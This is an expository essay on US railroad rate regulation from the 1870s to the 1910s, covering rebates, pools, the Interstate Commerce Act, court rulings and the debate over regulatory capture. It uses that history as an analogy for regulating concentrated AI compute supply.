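# Railroad rate regulation as a model for governing AI compute

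## The railroad problem and the AI compute problem

Railroad rate regulation was government control of the prices American railroads charged. Several states tried it in the 1870s. Congress followed with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The ICC was one of the earliest national regulatory agencies in the United States, and it was the federal railroad regulator until it was abolished at the end of 1995.

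Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this history. Training and running AI models takes a great deal of compute, the processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, and a few firms control much of the supply. Some writers compare the railroad and AI investment booms. *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past* (Wooldridge, 2025) finds "extraordinary parallels" between them. Legal scholars make a narrower comparison. A railroad often owned the only practical route to market, and they argue that the owners of compute hold a similar position over everyone who builds on it.

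The main railroad problem was rate discrimination rather than high prices in general. Railroads charged customers different prices for like service without a matching difference in cost, a complaint the economist Arthur Hadley (1885) accepted as true in *Railroad Transportation*. He put the average freight charge at about a cent and a quarter per ton per mile, lower than anywhere else in the world and roughly half the level of fifteen years before, and estimated the average return to investors at under 4 per cent. Five cents a bushel on wheat hardly changed the price of a loaf, but a miller could go out of business if a railroad took five cents off for his neighbour and not for him.

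### Fixed costs and rate wars

Discrimination grew out of the way railroads incur costs. A company must pay its debts and the costs of its track, bridges and stations whether or not the trains are full. Suppose a line has fixed costs of $1,000,000 a year, carries 500,000 tons a year, and spends another $1 on each ton. Spread evenly, the fixed costs come to $2 a ton, so the line breaks even at a price of $3 a ton.

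Now suppose that 300,000 of those tons start from a city with a second railroad, and competition lowers the price there to $1.50. Each of these tons covers its $1 running cost and contributes 50 cents to fixed costs, or $150,000 in all. For the line to break even, the remaining $850,000 of fixed costs must come from the other 200,000 tons, whose shippers have no second railroad. Those shippers must pay $5.25 a ton, of which $4.25 goes to fixed costs and $1 to running costs.

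Hadley denied that captive shippers subsidise shippers of competitive traffic, as they appear to, and the arithmetic supports him on one point. If the line gave up the competitive traffic, the whole million in fixed costs would fall on 200,000 tons and the break-even price would rise to $6. Cheap traffic helps to cover the fixed costs as long as it pays more than $1 a ton. In Hadley's account, a manager doesn't set captive rates to cover the shortfall, but charges each customer whatever yields the most profit, a practice known as charging what the traffic will bear. If the captive traffic in the example will bear only $4, the line charges $4 instead of the $5.25 it needs to break even, and loses $250,000 a year.

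Hadley used an example of his own to explain why rivals cut rates so deeply. A railroad carries 100,000 tons a month at 25 cents a ton, of which 10 cents pays for running the trains, 5 cents for repairs and general expenses, and 10 cents for interest. A parallel railroad opens and offers 20 cents, then 15, then 11. If the first railroad matches the 11-cent rate, it loses 14 cents on every ton it carries. If it refuses the business, it loses 15 cents on every ton it does not carry, because it must still pay for repairs, general expenses and interest. It therefore keeps cutting until the rate falls to the 10-cent cost of running the trains.

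A grocer in the same position would stop selling until his rival raised prices, since most of his expenses stop when his sales do. Bankruptcy would also take a grocer out of the market, whereas a bankrupt railroad keeps operating, stops paying interest, and competes more recklessly than before. Rivalry between the New York Central and the Pennsylvania cut the first-class rate from Chicago to New York from $1.88 per hundred pounds in 1868 to 25 cents by the summer of 1869.

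This logic depends on spare capacity. Hadley noted that around 1867 many railroads had all the traffic their iron rails could carry, so they had little reason to seek more. Steel rails and heavier cars then allowed them to carry more traffic.

### Secret rebates and the short haul

A railroad that cut its published price gave the lower rate to everybody, and its rivals matched it within days. A secret cut to one customer was cheaper and worked better. C. M. Wicker, a former railroad official, explained the method to a Senate committee investigating railroads in 1885. At an Iowa station with five or six grain dealers, a competing line a few miles off was drawing away the grain. If he gave all the dealers a lower rate, the news would soon get out and the advantage would vanish. So he picked one energetic man, gave him a discount of 3 or 4 cents per hundred pounds, and let him take the trade.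 Wicker agreed that this built up one dealer and destroyed the others.

New York had already found the practice to be widespread. In 1879, after merchants in New York City demanded an inquiry, the state Assembly appointed a committee under A. Barton Hepburn. Its evidence and 1880 report fill most of the eight volumes of the Assembly's *Proceedings of the Special Committee on Railroads*. Five Syracuse grocery firms paid a flat 9 cents when the published rates ran from 18 to 37 cents, depending on the class of goods. Hadley took from the testimony an estimate that special rates covered about 90 per cent of the New York Central's Syracuse business and half of its total business. One witness agreed that shippers could get a special rate just by asking, but those who did not know to ask paid the full price.

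Standard Oil was the notorious case. The committee reported that the main railroads to the coast gave the company rebates of between 40 cents and $3.07 a barrel, and that Standard Oil had bought or leased their oil terminals. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Railroad also began paying Standard Oil a "commission" of 20 cents on every barrel of oil the railroad shipped, so rival refiners were paying Standard Oil whenever they used that railroad.

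Other evidence from the same investigation complicates the story. A list from the Erie Railroad, printed as the New York Assembly's *Statement of Amounts Paid for Overcharges and Rebates on Oil*, shows payments of $188,127.78 to a shipper named A. Neyhart in 1873 and only $469.11 to Standard Oil. The list covers one railroad in one year and mixes rebates with refunds of overcharges, so it does little to clear Standard Oil, but it does show that rebating was a general practice. A witness in the New York Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Railroads* also attributed much of Standard Oil's success to the ability of its managers, whom he thought smarter than himself.

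Railroads could favor some shippers through the supply of cars as well as through rates. A fair rate did not help a shipper who had no cars to carry his oil. In the New York Assembly's *Testimony of W. T. Scheide*, an oil shipper's representative complained that the Pennsylvania Railroad had discriminated against his side in supplying cars.

Discrimination between places caused as much anger as discrimination between people. Shipping flour to New York cost 20 cents per hundred pounds from Milwaukee but 30 cents from Rochester, which was hundreds of miles nearer. W. W. Mack, a Rochester manufacturer, found he could save 14 cents per hundred pounds on goods for Cincinnati by sending them east to New York first and then back west through Rochester on the same railroad.

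To a shipper, paying more than a competitor for the same service was plain robbery. Hadley answered with an example about oyster growers in Delaware. Those at a place he called X could afford $1 per hundred pounds to ship to Philadelphia, but they could only half fill the daily car. Growers farther away, at Y, had another route and would use this one only if the railroad charged them 75 cents for the stretch from X onward. The car would not pay if it ran full at 75 cents or half full at $1, but it would pay if half the load went at each price. The growers at X, who had protested loudly, chose to pay the higher rate rather than lose the car.

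The example is sound, but it justifies a higher local rate only where the service would otherwise disappear. Hadley conceded that short-sighted managers often flagrantly exaggerated local differences in rates. An outsider could seldom tell a necessary difference from an exploitative one without seeing the railroad's costs, and every later regulator faced the same difficulty.

### How a pool worked

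Railroad managers disliked rate wars even more than their customers disliked discrimination. Their simplest remedy was to meet and agree on a price, but such agreements rarely held. On the illustrative line, the price is $3 a ton and carrying one more ton costs $1. If every railroad keeps to $3, any one of them can secretly offer a large shipper $2.50 and clear $1.50 on each ton it wins. Every railroad knows this and suspects the others of doing it. The cheating was also hard to detect. In one version, which Hadley called underweighing, the shipper paid the full rate but sent more goods than he paid for.

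To remove the temptation, competing railroads formed pools, in which they agreed to divide the traffic, or the money from it, in fixed shares. A line that exceeded its share either handed freight to the others or paid them. The best-organised pool, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, grew out of an attempt at pooling by a few Georgia railroads in 1873. Under its rules, a line that carried too much gave up the excess receipts, less an allowance for the expense of carrying, which the managers deliberately set too low to cover that expense. In the illustration, a line that won an extra ton at $3 might keep 80 cents and pay over $2.20. Since the ton cost $1 to carry, the line would lose 20 cents on it.

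Pools worked best among railroads of similar length and strength. Three such railroads ran between Chicago and Omaha, and from 1870 they split their through business equally for many years with little bickering. The lines between Chicago and the Atlantic coast had more trouble. After an exhausting rate war in 1876, they agreed in 1877 on how to divide the westbound traffic and set up a joint committee under Albert Fink, who had run the southern association. The New York Central ended the arrangement in 1881, and eight months of rate war followed. Peace lasted from 1882 until 1884, when new lines, some built by speculators, set off another rate war.

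Railroads that pooled their traffic between two cities still had an incentive to cheat, because each wanted more of it. Freight agents a thousand miles from head office had wide discretion over the business they solicited, and Hadley thought they were perhaps the most frequent cause of the rate wars. Members also quarrelled over their shares, and when one left, the rest had no remedy because American courts generally refused to enforce pooling contracts. Hadley wanted the state to recognise and supervise pools, as European governments did. The railroads therefore stood to gain from government too, since a public authority could punish secret rebates and their own associations could not.

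### The layers of AI supply

A comparable power in AI would lie at a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms that others cannot avoid dealing with them. *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023), which the law professor prepared for a United States Senate forum, describes four layers of supply. The bottom layer is hardware, the design and manufacture of chips. The second is cloud computing, in which firms rent out the data-centre capacity that AI developers need. The third is the models, with the data and software connections that let other companies use them. The top layer is applications, the products that the public sees. Sitaraman describes the chip layer as extremely concentrated and the cloud layer as dominated by three firms, which would make both chokepoints.

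Sitaraman likened cloud computing and AI models to electricity because many other activities depend on them and because they require large amounts of capital before they have any customers. He worried most about firms that own several layers. A cloud company with its own applications could charge rival developers more, or shut them out. Such a developer's position resembles the Rochester miller's, except that the cloud company also competes with its customer.

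The evidence of abuse is stronger for railroads than for AI compute. The Hepburn Committee had sworn testimony and the railroads' own accounts. Sitaraman mostly lists abuses that dominant firms could commit, though he did point to one existing practice, the fees and multi-year contracts that make it costly for customers to leave a cloud provider. The economics may also differ. The rate wars Hadley described depended on half-empty trains. A compute provider that has already rented out every chip has no reason to undercut anyone, and it would exercise its power by choosing which customers to serve first, much as the Pennsylvania Railroad did when it allocated oil cars.

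### Common carriage, rate control and separation

Three tools from the railroad era recur in proposals for AI. The oldest is common carriage, a business's legal duty to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, on reasonable and equal terms. The duty comes from the common law and is far older than railroads. The Senate investigators of 1885 complained that railroad companies were ignoring it. Sitaraman would require cloud providers to serve everyone at uniform, public prices.

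Rate regulation is public control of the prices a firm may charge, whether by a maximum, a minimum or an approved schedule. It supports the duty to serve, because a firm that must accept every customer could otherwise turn one away by quoting an unaffordable price. The published price schedule that the seller must follow is called a tariff, which here does not mean an import tax.

Structural separation bars the owner of a chokepoint from competing with the customers who depend on it. The case for it came from the coalfields of the 1870s, where a combination of railroads owned about three-quarters of the anthracite, or hard coal, and crushed small independent mines by denying them transport. Separation removes the motive for such treatment, so the regulator does not have to catch each instance. In AI, it would keep a cloud company out of the model or application business.

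### What counts as capture

All of these tools give power to a regulator, and the standard objection is that the regulated industry will come to control it. People loosely call this "capture", but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines the term more strictly. Regulation is captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give a falsifiable account of what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

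Under this test, an industry's profit from a rule does not prove capture, because the industry may gain by accident, through official error, or from a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the industry too. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, where abolishing or replacing the regulation would serve the public better.

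In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that the book's editors could not name a case that indisputably met it. The main difficulty is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the statutes that Congress has passed as the benchmark and asking whether an industry has pulled policy away from them.

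In capture over time, an agency created to restrain an industry later comes to serve it, and the original statute is a fair measure of how far the agency has drifted. But in capture at origin, the industry obtains the law itself, so the statute is suspect and a historian needs some other standard for what the public was owed in 1887.

The most quoted document in the railroad debate shows how easily people confuse the two. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission would grow friendlier with age and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Later writers have treated the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records an interested party's prediction and contains no direct evidence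 of what the commission did. Olney was also predicting capture over time. That he had to argue against repeal suggests that at least one railroad president did not yet see the law as serving his interests.

The distinction matters for compute because the remedies differ. Secure tenure and independent funding may keep an agency from drifting from its purpose, but they cannot repair a statute that the industry wrote for itself. The railroad record raises the questions of whom the regulation served, at first and later, and whether its tools would suit the supply of compute.

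## How the Interstate Commerce Act worked, 1887 to 1914

The states regulated railroad rates before Congress did. In the 1870s farmers who had organised through the Grange, a rural association founded in the previous decade, gained influence over several legislatures, mostly in the Midwest. These legislatures passed the Granger laws, some of which set maximum rates while others created commissions to set them. Illinois also limited what Chicago grain warehouses could charge, and a warehouse firm challenged the limit in Munn v. Illinois (1877). The Supreme Court upheld the limit, and in companion cases it upheld state control of railroad rates. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Smyth v. Ames*, quote Chief Justice Waite as saying that those who feared abuse by legislatures "must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

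In the Wabash case of 1886, however, the Supreme Court barred states from regulating interstate railroad rates. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to ship goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter trip, but the Court held that the state could not apply that law to an interstate journey, even to the part inside Illinois. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes state regulation as ineffective and sometimes corrupt, so shippers may not have lost much protection. But the ruling left interstate rates with no regulator, and only Congress could create one. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years before the compromise that became law on February 4, 1887.

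### What the 1887 Act required

The Act covered interstate and foreign traffic by rail and left traffic within a single state to that state. Section 1 required every charge to be "reasonable and just". Carriers already had this duty under common law, and Congress offered no formula for deciding which charges were reasonable.

Section 2 banned discrimination between people. A railroad could not charge one customer more or less than another for a similar service at the same time "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The ban covered rebates and any other device with the same effect, so the secret discount that Wicker gave to one Iowa grain dealer was now illegal. The few exceptions elsewhere in the Act included carrying goods cheaply for governments and charities and giving reduced rates to ministers of religion.

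Section 3 was broader and vaguer. It prohibited any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, place or kind of traffic "in any respect whatsoever", which was wide enough to cover the supply of cars as well as rates. It also required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but did not require them to let competitors use their tracks or terminals. Section 4 contained the long-and-short-haul rule. Section 5 banned pools and made each day of a pooling agreement a separate offence.

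Section 6 made compliance with the Act easier to check. Every railroad had to print its tariff in large type, keep copies at every station and file the tariff with the new commission. It had to give ten days' public notice of an increase. At first it could cut a rate immediately, but an 1889 amendment required three days' notice of cuts. Charging more or less than the tariff was unlawful.

The tariff came to bind the customer as well. Under the filed rate doctrine, which dates from 1895, a shipper owed the published price even if the carrier had promised a lower one. *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* (Kearney, Speta and colleagues, 2012) includes a late example of how harshly this rule against secret favours could punish ordinary bargaining. In the 1980s many trucking companies, which by then came under the same system, went bankrupt. Their trustees demanded that customers pay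 the difference between the filed rate and the lower rate they had negotiated, and in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to let the commission excuse them.

Section 20 let the commission demand annual reports covering each railroad's stock, debts, property, salaries, receipts and expenses. The reports were a first attempt to let outsiders see a railroad's costs. The National Archives counts them among the most successful parts of the law.

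The ban on pools was meant to keep railroads competing, but the published tariffs and the ban on rebates removed the method of competition they had used most. The legal historian James Ely, a contributor to Kearney and colleagues' work, calls the Act an "untidy compromise" between very different House and Senate bills. In his view, it never settled whether Congress wanted more competition or a stable cartel.

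### Who could gain from the long-and-short-haul rule

Section 4 prohibited a railroad from charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction. The railroad could still charge more per mile for the shorter trip. The rule applied only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and the commission could grant exceptions in special cases.

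The rule on long-haul and short-haul rates mattered to whole towns. Buck, in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (2025), argues that cheap long-haul rates gave big cities cheap materials, while the small places that supplied them struggled to develop beyond a single commodity. But it is less clear who would gain once railroads had adjusted to the rule.

The line from the earlier example has fixed costs of $1,000,000 a year and spends another $1 on each ton. Suppose its 300,000 competitive tons go to a city at the far end of the line, where a second railroad also runs, and its 200,000 captive tons go to towns along the way. The line charges $1.50 a ton to the city and $5.25 a ton to the towns, so it breaks even. Section 4 makes these prices illegal because the shorter haul costs more. The table shows some possible responses, assuming that the running cost is the same for both trips and that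 the line keeps its tonnage unless it abandons the city.

| Response | City pays per ton | Towns pay per ton | Railroad's annual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1.50 | $5.25 | Breaks even |
| Abandon the city traffic | – | $5.25 | Loses $150,000 |
| Cut the towns' rate to match | $1.50 | $1.50 | Loses $750,000 |
| Both railroads charge $3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | Breaks even |
| Both railroads charge $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | Earns $250,000 |

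If the railroad abandons the city, nobody on the line gains. The towns would have to pay $6 a ton for the railroad to break even again. If it cuts the towns' rate instead, their shippers save $750,000 a year entirely at the investors' expense. That could continue for some time, since a bankrupt railroad keeps running, but the railroad would have no money to replace worn-out track.

The rows in which both railroads raise the city rate are more surprising, but they are plausible if the second railroad also serves captive towns and must obey the same rule. At $3, the city's shippers pay $450,000 more than before and the towns' shippers pay $450,000 less. At $3.50, the towns still save $350,000 and the railroad earns a profit, both at the expense of the city's shippers. The rule also discourages rate wars. A railroad charging $3 everywhere that offers the city $2.50 must make the same cut for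 its towns, which costs it another $100,000 a year. Section 4 could therefore partly replace the pools that section 5 prohibited.

That result depends on every competitor being a railroad under the Act. A boat on a nearby river had no captive towns to protect, so it could take the city traffic as soon as the railroads raised their price. Railroads faced this dilemma at Nashville. The record of *East Tennessee, Virginia and Georgia Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1901) includes the commission's own finding that competition there forced them either to charge less to Nashville than to Chattanooga, which was nearer, or to give up the Nashville traffic.

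### A commission that needed a court

Congress designed the Interstate Commerce Commission to be independent. The President appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent. The first five had staggered terms of two to six years, and their successors had six-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party. The President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not work for a railroad, own its stock or bonds, or hold any other job.

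The commission's procedure was much weaker than its membership rules. Anyone could complain, including a town or a farmers' society that had suffered no direct loss, and the commission could also open an inquiry on its own. It sent the complaint to the railroad, investigated if the railroad did not settle, and wrote a report. If it found a violation, it ordered the railroad to stop, to compensate the injured shipper, or both.

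If a railroad ignored the commission's order, the commission had to petition a federal court, which could issue an injunction and fine the railroad up to $500 for each day it disobeyed. Either side could appeal to the Supreme Court if the dispute involved $2,000 or more. A shipper could either complain to the commission or sue for damages, but not both. Criminal penalties included fines of up to $5,000 per offence.

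The commission's findings of fact counted in court as prima facie evidence, so they stood unless other evidence outweighed them. But judges let both sides introduce new evidence and decided the whole matter again. A railroad therefore had little reason to present its full case to the commission. George Edmunds, a lawyer for the commission, complained in 1897 that the railroads customarily held back at that stage. Ely writes in Kearney and colleagues that courts treated the commission's findings as a sort of preliminary report.

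### The decisions of 1897

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions then took away most of the commission's power over rates. The first was *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, usually called the Maximum Rate Case. In May 1894 the commission had found the rates from Chicago and Cincinnati to eight southern cities unreasonable and ordered more than twenty companies not to exceed the maximum rates it set. The limit for the highest class of freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta was 86 cents per hundred pounds. The companies refused to comply, and the case reached the Supreme Court three years later.

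Edmunds argued that the commission could not call a rate unreasonable without deciding what a reasonable one would be, and that merely telling a railroad to be reasonable would be "a moral lecture". Justice David Brewer, writing for the Court, replied that judging a past rate is a judicial act but setting a future one is legislative, and that Congress had to grant such a large power expressly. Several states had done so, including Illinois, which had told its commission to make "a schedule of reasonable maximum rates". The federal Act contained no such words, and section 6 described tariffs that the railroads themselves established and could change after giving notice. Brewer thought it absurd for a court to enforce a rate that the railroad could then change at will.

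He could also cite the commission's own statement, made in July 1887 in one of its first cases, that it had no general power to make rates.

After this decision, the commission could find a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. If it rejected a charge of $1, the railroad could charge 99 cents, and the shipper would have to start again.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, in November 1897, similarly weakened the long-and-short-haul rule. Merchants in Troy, Alabama, had complained that shipping phosphate rock cost $3.22 a ton to Troy but $3.00 to Montgomery, although the Alabama Midland's trains passed through Troy and went another 52 miles to reach Montgomery. Shipping cotton to the Atlantic ports cost 47 cents per hundred pounds from Troy and 40 cents from Montgomery. The commission had ordered the railroads to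 stop charging Troy more on these routes.

The railroads answered that Montgomery had more railroads than Troy, as well as the Alabama River, which boats could use all year. The Court agreed that such competition could make the circumstances of the two hauls "dissimilar". When it did, section 4 did not apply, and the railroad did not have to ask the commission's permission first. The justices said that competition would not excuse every difference in rates. But railroads usually charged less for the longer haul because they faced competition at the far end, so the exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant to prevent.

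Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented from both decisions. In the Alabama case he wrote that the Court had gone far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes". This was somewhat too strong, since the commission could still investigate, enforce the publication of tariffs and pursue discrimination between individuals. The Court had expressly refused to let competition between routes justify different prices for two shippers using the same line. But the commission made only one successful appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the Maximum Rate Case.

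Ely, in Kearney and colleagues, puts the main responsibility on Congress because it wrote a vague law, seemed untroubled when the courts read it narrowly, and did not give the commission power over rates until 1906. His argument is persuasive on the Maximum Rate Case, since Congress could have copied the Illinois statute's wording in 1887 or added it in any later year.

### Fair value and its circularity

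Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was limiting how low any government could set rates. In 1877 Chief Justice Waite had told railroads to challenge rates at the polls rather than in court, but by 1890 the justices had decided that judges must review whether rates were reasonable. Encyclopedia.com's *Fair Return on Fair Value* explains the reasoning that a rate set too low took the owners' property without compensation. In 1894 the Court struck down a set of rates on that ground.

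Smyth v. Ames (1898) supplied a test for laws that reduced railroad rates. The Supreme Court asked how the railroads would have fared if Nebraska's 1893 reductions had been in force for the previous three years. It found that most of the companies would have operated at a loss, so it blocked the reductions but allowed the state to return to court if business improved. Justice Harlan, who had defended the commission's powers, wrote this opinion too. According to the Federal Judicial Center, he thought commissions of experts were better suited than legislatures to set rates.

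The U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad was entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it used for the public. To find that value, a court should consider the original cost of construction, later improvements, the present cost of construction, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, its probable earnings under the rates in question, and its operating expenses. The Court did not specify how much weight to give each factor.

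Two of the items make the test circular because they depend on the rates that the test is supposed to determine. Suppose a railroad earns $1,000,000 a year after expenses and investors will buy its securities at a price that yields 5 per cent. Its stocks and bonds are then worth $20,000,000. If the state cuts rates and earnings fall to $600,000, the securities are worth $12,000,000 at the same yield. The railroad still earns a fair return of 5 per cent on the new value, as it would after any other cut that left it a profit. But it needs the full $1,000,000 to earn 5 per cent on the old value, so no cut would be lawful by that measure.

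Valuing a railroad by its construction cost avoids this circularity, because that cost does not depend on what the railroad charges. But when prices change, the original cost can differ greatly from the cost of building it today, and each side could argue for the figure that suited it. In the Minnesota Rate Cases of 1913, the Court admitted that there was no formula for finding fair value.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not abandon the fair value test until 1944, in Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Company. Fair value, it wrote, is "the end product of the process of rate-making not the starting point". The company had wanted its rates based on a value of $66 million, the cost of rebuilding its property. The regulator used about $33.7 million, which reflected what the company had spent, less depreciation. By the company's measure it had been earning 3.27 per cent a year, yet it had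 not asked for an increase. Its return on the money invested was about 9 per cent. The Court now judged rates by their result instead of the method used to set them. Rates were acceptable if they let the company cover its costs, attract capital and pay investors about what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

### The repairs of 1903 to 1913

Congress began to repair the 1887 Act with the Elkins Act of 1903, which dealt with rebates. The original criminal penalties applied to a railroad company's officers and agents. The new law also made the company liable and punished shippers who asked for or accepted a rebate. Any departure from the published tariff was enough for a conviction, so prosecutors did not have to find another shipper who had paid more for the same service. Fines ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, but Congress dropped the prison sentences it had added in 1889. Railroads lost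 money on rebates and supported the law, which still gave the commission no power over rates.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 overrode the Maximum Rate Case. After a complaint and a hearing, the commission could now set a maximum rate for the future. Its orders took effect without court approval, usually after thirty days, and a railroad that objected had to ask a judge to stop them. A railroad that disobeyed an order faced a penalty of $5,000 a day. The act also extended the commission's authority to oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping cars, and the commission's staff grew from 178 in 1905 to 527 in 1909. In 1910 the Supreme Court made clear that judges should not overturn an order merely because they would have decided differently.

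The 1887 Act let the commission prescribe a uniform system of accounts if it thought this practicable, but gave it little means of enforcing one. The Hepburn Act barred railroads from keeping accounts the commission had not approved, and let the commission's examiners inspect the books. This made it harder to hide a rebate under another heading, and let the commission compare costs between railroads.

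The commodities clause of the same Act was a form of structural separation. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry across state lines any goods it had mined or made, or any it owned or had an interest in. Congress exempted timber and whatever the railroad needed for its own use. The clause was aimed mainly at railroads that owned hard-coal mines.

The clause had a large gap because the Supreme Court held in 1909 that owning shares in a mining company did not count as having an interest in its coal. A railroad could therefore transfer its mines to a separate company and keep the shares. The Court narrowed this gap in 1911, when it ruled against a railroad that ran its coal company as one of its own departments. Even so, a railroad could still legally own a mining company, and each case required proof of how closely the railroad controlled the mine.

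In 1910 western railroads announced a general increase in rates, and Congress responded with the Mann-Elkins Act. The commission could now suspend an increase for up to ten months while it investigated, and the railroad had to prove that the new rate was reasonable. Under the 1887 Act, railroads had benefited from delay because they collected the higher rate while shippers argued about it. After 1910, shippers kept paying the old rate during a suspension, which could be costly for a railroad whose wage and material costs were rising.

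The Mann-Elkins Act also revived the long-and-short-haul rule by deleting the words about similar circumstances from section 4. A railroad in the Alabama Midland's position could no longer decide for itself that competition justified a higher rate to the nearer town. It had to apply to the commission for an exception. Congress also brought telephone and telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Act and created a Commerce Court to hear railroad cases, but abolished the court three years later.

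Once the commission had power over maximum rates, it faced the problem that Smyth v. Ames had created for the states. It could not defend a low rate in court without evidence of what a railroad's property was worth, and the companies had most of that evidence. The Valuation Act of 1913 required the commission to value all railroad property in the country. For each railroad, it had to find the original cost of the property, the cost of building it again, and the cost of building it again less depreciation. None of these figures depends on the rates a railroad charges, so they offered a way to avoid basing rates on a value that itself depends on rates. But Congress did not say which figure was the fair value.

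## Kolko's case that the railroads wanted federal regulation

Historians long described the Interstate Commerce Act as a victory of farmers and merchants over the railroads. *Railroads and Regulation, 1877-1916* (1965), by the socialist historian Gabriel Kolko, reversed that account. Kolko argued that competition was growing and that the railroads' own agreements could not contain it. In his account, railroad managers felt more threatened by state legislatures than by Washington, so they sought, shaped or welcomed each federal law, and the Interstate Commerce Commission gave them stability. If he was right, the Act was a case of regulatory capture from the start.

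Kolko called the outcome "political capitalism", a term that the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Gabriel Kolko's Contribution* (2014) traces to the sociologist Max Weber. Under political capitalism, businesses use politics to obtain the stability and predictability they cannot secure in the market, and they need not bribe anyone to do so. The Future of Freedom Foundation's *Gabriel Kolko Revisited* (2013) quotes Kolko's phrase "the functional unity of major political and business leaders", which describes an elite whose members already want much the same things.

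Kolko first made the argument in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), which covers 1900 to 1916 and industries such as steel, oil, meatpacking and banking. The 1965 book starts in 1877 and treats the railroads as the industry in which political capitalism began.

### Competition, pools and the states

Kolko wrote that freight rates fell almost continuously from 1877 to 1916, even though railroads were merging. In *Big Business and the Rise of American Statism*, a 1969 libertarian speech that quotes Kolko at length, Childs adds that rate wars halved rates between July and October 1881. Rates across the country fell another 20 per cent between 1882 and 1886. Seven companies formed a southwestern pool in September 1876, but it collapsed early in 1878. Kolko concluded that the federal government stepped in because the railroads lacked a monopoly.

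Pool managers came to a similar view. Albert Fink wrote in an 1876 letter that voluntary cooperation might fail and that "governmental supervision and authority" might be necessary. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard quotes the letter in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, which draws heavily on Kolko. In 1879 Joseph Nimmo, the government's railroad statistician, reported that managers generally wanted a government-controlled confederation of railroads to divide competitive traffic.

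This part of the case is strong, and it agrees with Hadley's account of why pools broke down. But a falling average rate is weak evidence of what captive shippers paid, because competition could be fierce in Chicago while a farmer 50 miles away had only one railroad. On the illustrative line from the earlier sections, the average is $3 a ton whether everyone pays $3 or the city pays $1.50 and the towns pay $5.25.

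Kolko's claim about the states is less convincing for 1887. State rules varied, and no state could control the full rate for a journey across several states. As early as 1877, John A. Wright, a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad, wanted the federal government to fix rates and prosecute anyone who broke them. But the Wabash decision had already freed interstate rates from state control, and the 1887 Act left local rates to the states, so a railroad that mainly feared state legislatures gained little from the Act. According to Rothbard, the head of the New York Central and its attorney had also been early converts to state commissions.

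Kolko's claim fits the 1910s better. In 1914 a committee representing most of the nation's railroads called for comprehensive federal control, and two years later its counsel, Alfred Thom, asked Congress to make federal regulation exclusive. Thom also wanted the commission to set minimum rates, which would have limited price-cutting directly.

### What the railroads asked Congress for

The first significant federal bill, in 1876, would have banned rebates. Independent oil producers in Pennsylvania had asked for it because they resented Standard Oil's rebates, and an attorney for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad apparently drafted it. When it failed, the producers drafted another and collected nearly 15,000 signatures. Kolko pointed out that they were hostile to Standard Oil and friendly to the railroads. The episode supports his claim that railroads and some shippers had a common interest,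 though here the shippers seem to have led.

The main disagreement was over pools. A bill from Representative John Reagan of Texas, which the House passed in 1878, banned rebates and pools and left enforcement to the courts. Fink told the Senate the next year that he supported publishing rates and banning rebates. But he wanted competing railroads to agree on a tariff, federal experts to approve it, and the law to enforce it. Charles Francis Adams, a railroad leader who later ran the Union Pacific, wrote two bills that would have legalised pools under a federal commission. He told a congressman that with the right commissioners "any bill would produce the desired results".

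Railroad men then said much the same in public. John Green, a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, testified in 1884 that most railroads "would be delighted" if a commission set rates that assured them dividends of 6 per cent. That was about one and a half times the return Hadley estimated investors were getting. No bill before Congress included such a guarantee. Green's remark is good evidence that managers would give up control of rates for a guaranteed income, but weaker evidence that they wanted the law Congress passed.

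In 1885 the Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce gathered opinions from railroad managers, boards of trade and farmers' organisations. Dozens of prominent railroad men testified, and by Rothbard's account all but one strongly endorsed the principle of federal regulation and almost all of the leaders wanted a commission.

This is the most impressive testimony Kolko had, but its timing makes it hard to interpret. The House kept passing Reagan's bill, and Strub notes in *With Iron Interlaced*, a study of the early railroad laws, that many railroads by then thought regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it in their own interest. A manager who preferred a commission to the court enforcement in Reagan's bill might still have preferred no law at all. Fink's 1876 letter is better evidence on this point because he wrote it two years before the House passed any such bill.

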